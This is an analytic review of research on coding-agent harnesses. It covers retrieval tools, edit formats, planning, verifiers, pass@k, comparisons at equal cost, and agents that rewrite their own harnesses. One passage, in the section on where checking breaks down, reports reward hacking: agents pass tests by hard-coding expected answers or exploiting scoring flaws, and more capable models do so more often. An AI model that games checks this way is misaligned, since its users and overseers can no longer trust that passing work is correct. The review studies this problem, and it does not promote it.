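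The evidence that semantic search helps coding agents comes mainly from vendors. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Jain, 2025) reports tests by Cursor, which sells a coding agent with semantic search. On Cursor's private set of questions about codebases, adding semantic search to text search raised accuracy by 12.5% on average. Every model improved, including the frontier ones, with gains from 6.5% to 23.5%.

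Jain also describes an experiment on Cursor's users in which both groups had the same model, but only one group's agent had semantic search. Users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when it had the tool, and 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. Without the tool, dissatisfied follow-up requests were 2.2% more common. Cursor doesn't publish the number of users or any margin of error.

These are small effects on finished work, partly because many requests don't need a search. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports a similarly modest result, with tasks taking 2% less time and no change in quality. Both companies had reason to report the most flattering result, which makes the small numbers more believable. Cursor kept the coding model fixed, but its harness improvement still required training an embedding model on records of agent sessions.

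Independent comparisons disagree on whether text search or semantic search works better. In *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), text search beat semantic search in four harnesses when both delivered their results directly into the conversation, but the test used 116 questions about old chats, which may be easier to search by keyword than code is. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), small models trained with semantic search picked the right code files more accurately than those trained with grep. The paper's explanation is that small models struggle to guess a project's own vocabulary. Because the researchers trained the models for each tool, the comparison doesn't show what a fixed model would gain from switching tools, but it suggests that semantic search matters less for models that are good at choosing search terms.

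A repository map lists the project's files and the names and parameters of the functions in each, so the model can choose where to look without opening every file. A code graph also records how parts of the code are connected, such as which functions call which. Before changing `final_price`, an agent could use the graph to find every function that depends on it, including indirect callers that text search would miss.

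The case for code graphs is strongest when an important connection can't be found from the wording of the code. *CodeCompass* (2026), a paper by the makers of a graph tool, reports that the tool raised the score on such tasks from 76.2% to 99.4%. But across all tasks, the model used the graph in only 42% of trials. When it didn't use the graph, it scored 80.2% on average, about the same as when it didn't have the tool.

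Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the best independent test in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*. They added an existing tool called CodeGraph to Claude Code and to three versions of mini-SWE-agent, each with a different model. They tested all four agents on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They also ran the agents without CodeGraph three times to measure chance variation.

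Pass rates stayed largely the same in seven of the eight settings and rose by 5.3 points in the other, Qwen-3.5 Plus on SWE-bench Verified. Costs rose by 8% to 28% in four settings, which was more than chance variation, and any changes in the other four were within chance variation.

In Claude Code, the graph reduced repeated reading by more than 75%, but each graph query returned 8 to 17 times as much text as other searches. The main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also stopped delegating searches to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs a third as much per token. In mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 kept searching as before and also queried the graph.

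According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a model can also get a useless answer from a correct graph if it starts from the wrong function, follows the wrong kind of connection, or stops one step too early. The paper recommends a repository map for teams that don't want to maintain a graph. That seems sensible given the results from Hu's team, although they tested only one graph tool.

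On current benchmarks, better retrieval seems to add little to the pass rate of a capable model that already has text search. These benchmarks may understate its value, because the tasks come from a small number of public projects that the models have probably seen in training. A company's private code is less familiar and often much larger. Cursor's effect on code retention was about nine times as large in bigger projects.

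### Specialised tools or a plain shell

The 2024 paper "SWE-agent" showed that tool design affects the score. It tested the effect of removing or altering one feature at a time while the model, GPT-4 Turbo, stayed the same. The agent scored higher with an edit command that rejected changes with syntax errors than with one that accepted them. It also scored higher with a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time than with one that showed 30 lines or the whole file.

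In their search tests, the model did worse with a command that showed matches one by one than with no special search command, because it tended to page through every match. It did best with a command that listed the matching files in one short summary. An extra tool can therefore lower the score by encouraging the model to waste steps.

GPT-4 Turbo also did worse with only a shell, the standard program for typing commands to a computer, than with the full SWE-agent interface. Two years later, Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models. One version of their harness had only a shell called bash, and the other also had specialised tools for reading, searching and editing files. Both kept the planning tool, the staged context strategy and the 128,000-token window.

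| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest Nemotron model lost more than half of its successes without the specialised tools. It kept calling tools from its training that the harness no longer offered, and 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such a call. The largest Nemotron model did slightly better with only bash. It combined several operations into one command, and its cost per task fell by 53% on SWE-bench Verified and 30% on Terminal-Bench.

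How much a model needs its tools doesn't depend only on its general ability. With the full set of tools, Mistral-Medium-3.5 was as good at fixing bugs as the largest Nemotron model, but with only bash it lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified. It ended 33% of its bash-only runs without editing any file, compared with 1% of its runs with the full set. Removing the other tools seemed to help on Terminal-Bench, though, where the model did most of its work through bash even when it had the full set.

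Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each task ran only once per setting. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, and only the smallest model's loss there is statistically significant. The full toolset also checked Python files for errors after each edit and refused edits to unread files, so the comparison tests the whole interface, not just the number of tools. The SWE-bench results still show that the same interface change can lower one model's score by 23 points and raise another's by 4, so a harness tuned for one model may need changing for the next.

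Specialised tools can also prevent waste that pass rates don't measure. Hu and colleagues measured how much agents reread code, rewrote near-identical scripts and reran tests without changing the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, this repetition accounted for 21% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent and 7% in Claude Code. One likely reason for the difference is that Claude Code's edit tool shows the updated code, whereas a shell command may change a file, or fail to, without printing anything.

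### When the model knows the change but can't express it

A model can find the right fix and still fail the task if the harness can't apply the edit as written. Each common edit format fails in a different way.

- In search and replace, the model quotes the old text exactly and then gives the new text. The edit fails if the quotation is slightly wrong, and it is ambiguous if the same text occurs twice.
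- In a line-number format, the model names the lines to change. A wrong number changes the wrong code.
- A unified diff, a standard format for recording changes, combines line numbers with a few unchanged lines around the edit. It is longer and requires correct counting.
- In whole-file replacement, the model writes out the complete new file. The edit nearly always applies, but it uses many more tokens.

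Fixing the shop's bug could run into the problem with search and replace. Suppose `prices.py` has a second function, for shipping discounts, that also contains the line `if not discount`. The model diagnoses the bug correctly and submits an edit to replace that line with `if discount is None`, but the text matches two lines and the harness can't determine which one to change. The model has to detect the error and quote more of the surrounding code.

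*Copy-as-Decode* (2026) measured this problem separately from the model's ability by using edits already known to be correct. Of 97 such edits written in a search-and-replace format, 11 produced the wrong file, always because the quoted text occurred more than once and the program followed the common rule of changing the first match. Unified diffs had no failures in the same test but needed more tokens.

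Models make mistakes when they write unified diffs. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) tested formats in which the harness relies only on line numbers to place each edit, and found them far less accurate than rewriting the full code. Models often gave the wrong numbers, even when each line had the correct number printed beside it.

How the harness handles a bad edit matters as much as the edit format. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) simulated files changing after the model read them but before its edit arrived. With strict matching, search and replace never changed the wrong code, because an edit that didn't match failed. Looser matching accepted more edits, but in multi-part changes it silently altered the wrong place 39% of the time. Strict matching is usually the better choice, because a failed edit adds a step while a silent error can ruin the task.

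The clearest recent case of a weak model held back by its edit format comes from Amazon Web Services. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaced text edits with edits to named parts of the program. The model can name a function, such as `prices.py::final_price`, and supply its new code. The harness parses the file to find the function, adjusts the indentation and rejects the edit if the result has a syntax error. The model no longer has to reproduce the old code exactly, and identical lines in different functions no longer make an edit ambiguous.

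On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5-nano's pass rate rose by 20.8 points with these tools. The share of its runs that produced no usable change fell from 46.6% to 7.2%. The model could already solve many of these tasks but had failed to deliver a solution. Frontier models gained only 1.2 to 5.0 points, though most of the models tested used 12% to 38% fewer tokens.

Kim's team tested their own tool. The new reading command may account for part of the gain, but the repository map can't, because both sides of the comparison had one. GPT-5-nano also used more computation, because runs that used to break down early now continued.

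Other studies support the idea that weaker models depend more on the edit format. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) reports that in the long-running benchmarks of the open-source harness Aider, diffs save tokens but fail to apply more often, especially when a weaker model writes them. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found that larger models are better at choosing text that identifies the right place to edit. The best format differs between models, so a harness that supports many models may need several formats.

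### Plans and advice

Many harnesses have the model write a plan and keep it up to date. In the version that Fan and colleagues tested, the model must split any task of about three or more steps into a list before doing anything else. The harness shows the current list before every later step, and the model marks each item as done when it finishes it.

| Model | Pass rate without the plan | Pass rate with the plan | Cost per task without the plan | Cost per task with the plan |
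|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

On SWE-bench Verified with the full set of tools, the plan nearly doubled the smallest model's pass rate by keeping it from stopping early. Without a plan, half of its runs ended within about 5 steps, and 69% ended without an edit. With a plan, the typical run lasted 40 steps, and 28% ended without an edit.

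The plan raised a weak model's score, but it could not help the larger models in the same way because they rarely gave up early. Their pass rates fell slightly, though the drops could easily be chance. The two strongest models became about 30% cheaper to run, mainly because they spent fewer steps checking work they had already finished.

General advice in the instructions can have a similar effect on cost. Hu and colleagues wrote seven principles based on the wasteful habits they observed. The principles tell the agent, for example, to state what it expects to find before reading more code, and to save and revise a script rather than write it again. In six of the eight settings, they reduced costs by between 8% and 42%, which was more than chance variation. Only one setting had a clear drop in pass rate, of 1.5 points.

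That is a better result than the same team got from the code graph, with only about a page of text. Gains like this are easy to miss because most of the recorded results are pass rates, but they could matter a great deal to a company with a fixed budget, since cheaper runs leave money for more tasks.

### Why the size of the gain varies so much

Most of the large gains in these experiments came from removing an obstacle that had stopped the model before it could finish. In the work of Lewis and of Fan's team, the obstacle was a full context window. For GPT-5-nano it was an edit format, and for the smallest Nemotron model it was missing tools or stopping early. Time limits similarly cut off GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench.

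The gain from removing an obstacle is roughly the share of runs it stops, multiplied by the share of those runs that succeed once it is gone:

gain ≈ (share of runs stopped) × (share of those that then succeed)

In the smallest context window Fan and colleagues tested, 78.7% of SWE-bench Verified runs overflowed without context management, and adding it raised the pass rate by 35.7 points. This implies that about 45% of the runs that had overflowed succeeded once they had room. In the largest window, only 8.7% overflowed, so preventing overflow could have added at most about 9 points, and the actual gain was 2.7. For GPT-5-nano, the share of runs without a usable change fell by 39 points and the pass rate rose by 21, so about half of those additional runs with a usable change succeeded. These estimates are rough because some of the stopped runs would have passed anyway and the changes had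 other effects.

A better model writes valid edits more reliably and is less likely to give up, so fewer of its runs stop early and need rescuing. But each rescued run is more likely to succeed, which is why the largest Nemotron model gained four times as much as the smallest from context management in a tight context window. If training halted, developers would have models that already rarely run into many of the ordinary obstacles, at least on short bug fixes. Longer tasks would make some of those obstacles common again, since a week of work can fill almost any context window.

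## When do checking and repeated attempts help, and when are they just more computation?

A coding agent with enough room, time and tools to finish a task can still submit wrong work. Its harness can make the model check the result before stopping, or it can run several attempts and choose one. Both can raise a fixed model's pass rate, but they usually use more computation.

### LangChain's 14-point gain

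LangChain attributes much of its gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to checking. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that the company raised its agent's score from 52.8% to 66.5%, a gain of about 12 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, while keeping GPT-5.2-Codex as the model.

The most common failure was that the model wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain made five main changes:

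- Checking before finishing. New instructions tell the model to plan, build, test and fix, and to compare the result with the task description instead of its own code. When the model tries to stop, the harness reminds it to check the result against the task once more.
- A description of the environment. The harness lists the nearby folders and installed tools at the start. The instructions also explain that automatic tests will grade the work, so the model should follow file paths exactly.
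- Time warnings. The harness prompts the model to finish building and start checking before time runs out.
- Loop detection. The harness counts edits to each file and, past a set number, suggests a new approach. In some runs the model had tried small variations of the same broken fix more than ten times.
- Uneven reasoning effort. The model uses the highest setting, "xhigh", for planning and final checking, and the next one down, "high", for the work in between.

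Trivedy gives separate scores only for the reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| xhigh throughout | 53.9% |
| high throughout | 63.6% |
| xhigh, then high, then xhigh | 66.5% |

Using the most reasoning throughout lowered the score by almost 10 points compared with "high", because more runs hit the time limit. The mixed setting's 2.9-point lead over "high" could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating Deep Agents CLI on Terminal Bench 2.0* (Trivedy and Yurtsev, 2025) reports two runs of an earlier version of the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 44.9% and 40.4%, a difference of 4.5 points. The full 13.7 points are much less likely to be due to chance.

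It is less clear that checking produced the gains. Trivedy doesn't give the reasoning setting behind the original 52.8%. If it was xhigh, and the 53.9% came from the improved harness, then the other changes added only about a point at that setting, and most of the gain came from letting runs finish on time. Trivedy reports only scores, not the tokens and cost that LangChain's software records for every run, so the final harness may have used more computation than the first.

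LangChain also tuned the harness on the tasks it was scored on. After a round of runs, a group of agents analysed the logs for errors, and the team changed the harness to prevent those errors. Some of the changes suit the benchmark more than ordinary work. Trivedy notes, for example, that real coding usually has no strict time limit. He warns against changes that fit one task too closely, but doesn't mention holding out tasks for a final test. By contrast, *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) uses one set of tasks to search for a better harness and a separate set only to score the harnesses it selects.

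Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% in an earlier version of the improved harness. Trivedy attributes the lower score to LangChain not repeating the tuning for Claude. The score falls between the model's scores in Claude Code and Terminus 2 on the same benchmark, so LangChain's harness gave Claude no clear advantage. The 13.7-point gain is therefore best read as what a team can achieve by studying one model's failures on one set of tasks. It would probably be smaller on new tasks or with another model.

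### What pass@k measures

A harness can also start the same task over several times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ, and one may succeed where another fails. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it for a task, researchers run n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

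Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures.

Suppose an agent tries to fix the online shop's discount bug 10 times and passes 3 times. Its pass rate for a single attempt is 30%. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A benchmark's pass@5 is the average of this figure over all its tasks.

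Pass@k is an upper limit on what choosing among k attempts can achieve, because somebody still has to choose which fix to use. To get a working fix 92% of the time from five attempts, a developer needs a verifier that always recognises a correct fix. A random choice works 30% of the time, however many attempts there are.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's hidden tests. A developer with a new bug doesn't have those tests, so 56% is an upper limit on the share of tasks that could be solved by choosing one of the 250 attempts.

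The team's experiments on mathematics show how far the accuracy of the chosen answers can fall below that limit. As the number of answers per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When the harness had to choose one answer, either by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

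### Choosing an attempt without the hidden tests

More recent verifiers do better but still miss most of the possible gain. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the records of two attempts at a time and rate each on a 20-level scale. Their method averages all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, whereas an ordinary judge reports only the most likely level. It repeats each comparison, rates three aspects separately, and submits the attempt that does best overall.

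| Benchmark | Attempts at each task | Average single attempt | Attempt chosen by the verifier | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The verifier captured 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. The Terminal-Bench gain equals three tasks and required five times as many attempts, plus all the comparisons. The SWE-bench attempts came from three different models, so that result isn't a fixed-model gain. Choosing among the three added only 1.4 points to the 76.8% that the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored alone.

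Telling a good attempt from a bad one is hard even with the full record. The best version of Kwok and colleagues' verifier picked the successful attempt over a failed one 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) shows a similar problem, with 139 of 180 scores between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

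In *SWE-World* (2026), a model trained specifically to verify code raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2% by choosing among eight attempts. That is a much larger gain than Kwok's team found, partly because a model that fails 45% of the time has more room to improve. But two other trained verifiers reached only about 59% with the same number of attempts, so training doesn't guarantee a good verifier. Although the coding model stayed fixed, the gain didn't come only from the harness, because it also depended on training the verifier.

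An unreliable verifier limits how much additional attempts can help. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct fix but also accepts 10% of wrong ones, and the harness submits the first accepted fix. If half of all attempts are correct, about 91% of accepted fixes will be correct. If only 5% are correct, that share falls to 34%, because most attempts are wrong. Running more attempts makes it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but it doesn't change the 34%. A slightly unreliable verifier therefore does the most damage on hard tasks, where repeated attempts could add the most.

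### Comparing harnesses at equal cost

A harness that makes five attempts should be compared with a simpler one that has the same budget. The simpler harness could use that budget for extra attempts, more steps or a higher reasoning setting. Both budgets should include any model calls used to choose an attempt. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) records whether those calls counted towards the budget in each controlled study it surveys.

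Repeated attempts can look cheaper than they are when the cost of choosing among them is left out. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The DeepSeek figure assumes that a correct attempt is always chosen when there is one, and that choosing it costs nothing.

Two studies with equal budgets suggest that a harness can do more than add computation. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026), better instructions raised the score on a set of spreadsheet tasks by 35.2 points. Spending the same maximum budget on parallel attempts raised it by 4.3 points, even when the best attempt was always chosen, and having the model keep revising its answer lowered it by 5.3. But on a question-answering benchmark, the instructions added 2.3 points and parallel attempts added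 1.9, so the instructions were barely better than extra computation there.

The other study, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), compared checking with repetition more directly. It gave two harnesses the same model and 40 million tokens each to write a program that fits 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. OpenEvolve, an existing harness, generates each new program in a single model reply. Vesper, the team's own harness, has an agent run and debug each program before submitting it, which uses several times as many tokens per program. Vesper produced fewer programs but reached higher scores. The harnesses differ in other ways too, and this is only one mathematical puzzle, but here running and debugging each program was a better use of the budget than producing more programs.

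Applying an equal budget after the runs are over can also be misleading. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks and counted every run above about 7,900 output tokens as a failure.

| Harness | Median output tokens per run | Pass rate without a limit | Pass rate with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6,400 | 82.7% | 53.5% |
| OpenCode | 7,300 | 82.9% | 49.2% |
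| mini-SWE-agent | 9,900 | 82.7% | 33.7% |

With the limit applied, three equal harnesses were spread across 20 points. As Liu and Han point out, their ranking then mostly reflects how many tokens each harness normally uses. The agents couldn't adapt to the limit because it didn't exist while they were working. It is better to set the budget in advance and tell the agent about it, much as LangChain did with time.

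Matching budgets exactly is difficult when a harness adds several kinds of model calls. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) approximates a match for web-browsing agents by giving the plain agent 15 steps and agents with added modules at most 10. The plain agent still usually uses fewer tokens in total.

Another option is to compare the cost per solved task, which *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends over counting tokens. Harnesses with similar pass rates can have very different costs. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task among such harnesses. But an average can hide how much the additional solutions cost. Suppose one harness solves 60 of 100 tasks at $1 per task attempted, and another solves 65 at $2. The cost per solved task rises from $1.67 to $3.08, but the five additional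 solutions cost $20 each. That may be worth paying to fix a serious security bug but not a spelling mistake.

Even when score and cost rise together, the extra computation may not have caused the improvement. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several harnesses on a set of puzzle games, and the ones with higher average scores also cost more. Extra reasoning may have helped, but success also raises cost, because an agent that solves one level then uses tokens on the next. More computation also doesn't reliably help. According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, an earlier study found that higher reasoning effort gave agents equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

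### Where checking breaks down

Software is unusually easy to check because an agent can run it, whereas many other kinds of work have no automatic tests. But passing a test doesn't prove that the code is correct. If a shop's only test is that `final_price(40, 0)` returns 40, a function that ignores the discount and returns the full price will pass.

Tests can also give inconsistent results on the same fix, as Brown and colleagues found for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks. A wrong fix has many chances to pass by luck in 250 attempts. The team's overall results stayed much the same without those tasks, so inconsistent tests don't explain the gain, but a harness that retries until the tests pass could still accept a wrong fix this way.

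When an agent writes its own tests, it can build the same misunderstanding of the task into both the code and the test, for example by treating a zero discount as an error in both. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined how much such tests help on SWE-bench Verified. With the usual mini-SWE-agent instructions, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4% of tasks and solved 359 of 500. When instructed to write at least one test file per task, it did so for nearly all tasks and again solved 359. It solved 27 tasks it had failed before, failed 27 it had solved, and used 19.8% more output tokens.

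The team also told two models that usually write tests not to write any. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner 9 fewer, though both drops could be chance, and their input tokens fell by 49% and 33%. The effect may be small partly because many of the test files check very little. In tasks it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four times as many statements that print a value as statements that check one.

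These results cast doubt on the idea that telling a capable model to write more tests will improve its work, but they don't mean that checking is useless. Each model ran only once under each set of instructions, some runs used different versions of the harness, and the agents could still run the project's existing tests. *REAgent* (2026), which has a model write and refine tests before using them to fix bugs, reports substantial gains even though many of the tests are wrong. LangChain's reminder to compare the result with the task description may be more useful than asking for more tests, since it targets the misunderstanding of the task.

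An agent can also run a sensible check on the wrong thing. Kwok and colleagues describe a task in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed one, it created a new database and never confirmed that the two queries gave the same result on the real one. An ordinary judge gave the two attempts the same rating in 88 of 100 trials.

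The worst case is an agent that passes the test by exploiting a flaw in it. Vesper, the circle-packing harness, has a second agent inspect each program and reject any that exploits the scoring method, such as one with the expected answers written into it. Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models produced such programs more often. Repeated attempts make this worse because the harness keeps the highest-scoring program. If one program in a thousand exploits a loophole, the harness will keep that one, and in a system like Vesper later attempts would build on it.

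## Can AI systems find better harnesses by themselves?

Most of the harness changes described so far came from engineers, who read records of failed runs and changed the code to prevent the failures. A harness is a program, so a coding agent can do this work too. Since 2025 several research teams have had agents rewrite harnesses while the weights of the model inside stayed fixed. The agents have greatly improved simple harnesses, but there is much less evidence that they can improve one that engineers have already refined.

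### The search, step by step

An automated search has an optimiser, which is the coding agent that edits the harness, and a target model, which is the fixed model that runs inside it. The optimiser may use the same model as the target or a different one. A typical search goes as follows:

1. Run the target model in a starting harness on a set of training tasks, and save the scores and the full record of each run.
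2. Have the optimiser read the code, scores and records, and look for the causes of failures.
3. Have it edit the harness.
4. Run the target model in the edited harness and score the result.
5. Keep or reject the edit, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. Test the best harness on tasks that played no part in the search.

Suppose the starting harness has no tool for running tests. In the records, the target model fixes bugs like the one in the online shop, breaks something else and reports success. The optimiser adds a test tool, and the pass rate on the training tasks rises from 30% to 38%, so the search keeps the tool. It then adds an instruction to write a long plan, but the pass rate falls to 36%, so the search drops the instruction.

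The aim is to find the harness H with the highest expected score for a fixed model M:

H* = argmax over H of E[r(M, H, x)], using at most B evaluations

Here x is a task, r is the model's score on it in that harness, and E averages over tasks and the randomness in the model's replies. Any program that could surround the model is a possible harness, so no search can try them all.

The budget B matters because each evaluation requires running an agent on many tasks. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one pass over Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 at about $180. Scores also vary by chance, so the harness with the highest training score ranks first partly by luck. Step 6 corrects for this, but some of the best-known results were produced without it.

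### Five systems

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave an early demonstration of a coding agent editing its own harness. The name refers to a theoretical machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial, but the real system tests each change instead. The agent starts with one tool that runs shell commands and another that views and replaces whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier version of the agent, favoring versions that scored high and have few descendants. That version reads the records of its own runs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code.

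The system keeps every new version that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. This lets the search recover from bad edits, and two ancestors of the final agent scored below their parents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both optimiser and target, the score on part of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks. The agent learned to view files by line and edit by replacing text, but it also learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Some of the 30-point gain therefore came from extra computation. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes later systems that vary this design, including Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task.

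*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler loop with a stronger optimiser, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The optimiser can freely search a folder containing the code, scores and full run records of all earlier candidate harnesses. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in a few hours.

The optimiser seems to find better harnesses when it can read the full records of the runs. In a text classification test, the best harness reached 41.3% accuracy on the search tasks when the optimiser had only code and scores, 38.7% when it also had summaries of the runs, and 56.7% when it could read the full records.

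VeRO is mainly a controlled setting for comparing optimisers. It saves every edit, counts evaluations and blocks access to the test tasks. Ursekar and colleagues report 105 runs in which coding agents tried to improve agents built on GPT-4.1 mini, across five benchmarks of question answering, mathematics and customer service. The best configuration raised the average score from 50% to 61%. Nearly all the gain came from tasks that need tools. Scores on mathematics and science questions barely moved, even when the budget rose from 2 evaluations to 32.

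The optimisers in VeRO also favored editing prompts. After the first round of changes, more than half of their attempts included a prompt edit. When they could change only prompts, tool descriptions and settings, the average score reached just 54%, so by favoring prompt edits they probably missed some of the available gain.

*Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished Meta-Harness search. It summarises which edits helped on which kinds of tasks, then trains a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to patch the shared harness for each new task before the target model begins. For a bug in the Jinja2 library, the patch added an instruction for the target model to check recent changes to the project. For a Django bug, it allowed more steps for exploring and testing.

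On a set of bug fixes from 25 Python projects, these patches raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 50.7% with the shared harness to 64.0%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 70.7% to 88.0%. As with the trained verifiers, the gains depended on training a second model.

In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested how much of this machinery is necessary. They gave ordinary coding agents a target agent, some training tasks, a scoring command and a budget of between $5 and $25. The agents beat the best published optimisation method on all five benchmarks. Written advice on how to optimise didn't reliably help, and the $25 runs scored only about 3 points higher on average than the $5 runs.

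That comparison somewhat favors the coding agents, because Tsui's team copied the older methods' scores from another paper instead of rerunning the methods. The coding agents could also edit more of the target agent than some of the older methods could.

| System | Optimiser | Target model | Unseen test tasks? | Tried with other models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | Not for the main SWE-bench result | Yes |
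| Meta-Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes for classification and mathematics, no for Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Mathematics only |
| VeRO | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-4.1 mini | On most of the five benchmarks | Yes |
| Turbo Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.6, then a trained Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Yes | No |
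| AGL-SKILL | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4-mini | Yes | No |

### Do the gains hold on unseen tasks?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain was about a third smaller on a wider test. Its search on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score on 50 tasks from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark, which includes those tasks, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

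Meta-Harness's best-known coding result was not checked on separate tasks, because the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Lee and colleagues argue that splitting such a small benchmark would weaken the search, and they checked the harness for answers to specific tasks. The search started from Terminus-KIRA, a hand-made harness that already scored 74.7% with Opus 4.6, and ended at 76.4%, a gain of less than two tasks. Most of Meta-Harness's 18-point lead over Claude Code on the March leaderboard therefore came from the hand-made harness.

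Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tested Meta-Harness on tasks not used in its search, splitting Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search and 44 for the test. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target, the harness it found scored 50.5%, compared with 50.9% for the hand-made Terminus 2 and 52.3% for Terminus-KIRA. Patching the harness for each task raised the score to 55.5%, but the 3-point lead over Terminus-KIRA could be chance. The search had only half the usual tasks to learn from, so the result doesn't show what it could do with more data. This is still the most direct evidence on whether automated search improves a refined coding harness, and the search alone produced no improvement.

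The same team got much better results when it started from a simpler harness. On 150 unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Meta-Harness raised Haiku 4.5's score from 31.6% in mini-SWE-agent to 56.7% and cut the cost per task from 43 cents to 15. But the experiment stopped every run at 40 steps, although a limit of 250 is common, and counted unsubmitted work as a failure. Runs in the original harness averaged 35.5 steps, so many must have hit the limit, while runs in the new harness averaged 18.8. Much of the gain probably came from finishing within the limit, which would make this another case of removing an obstacle.

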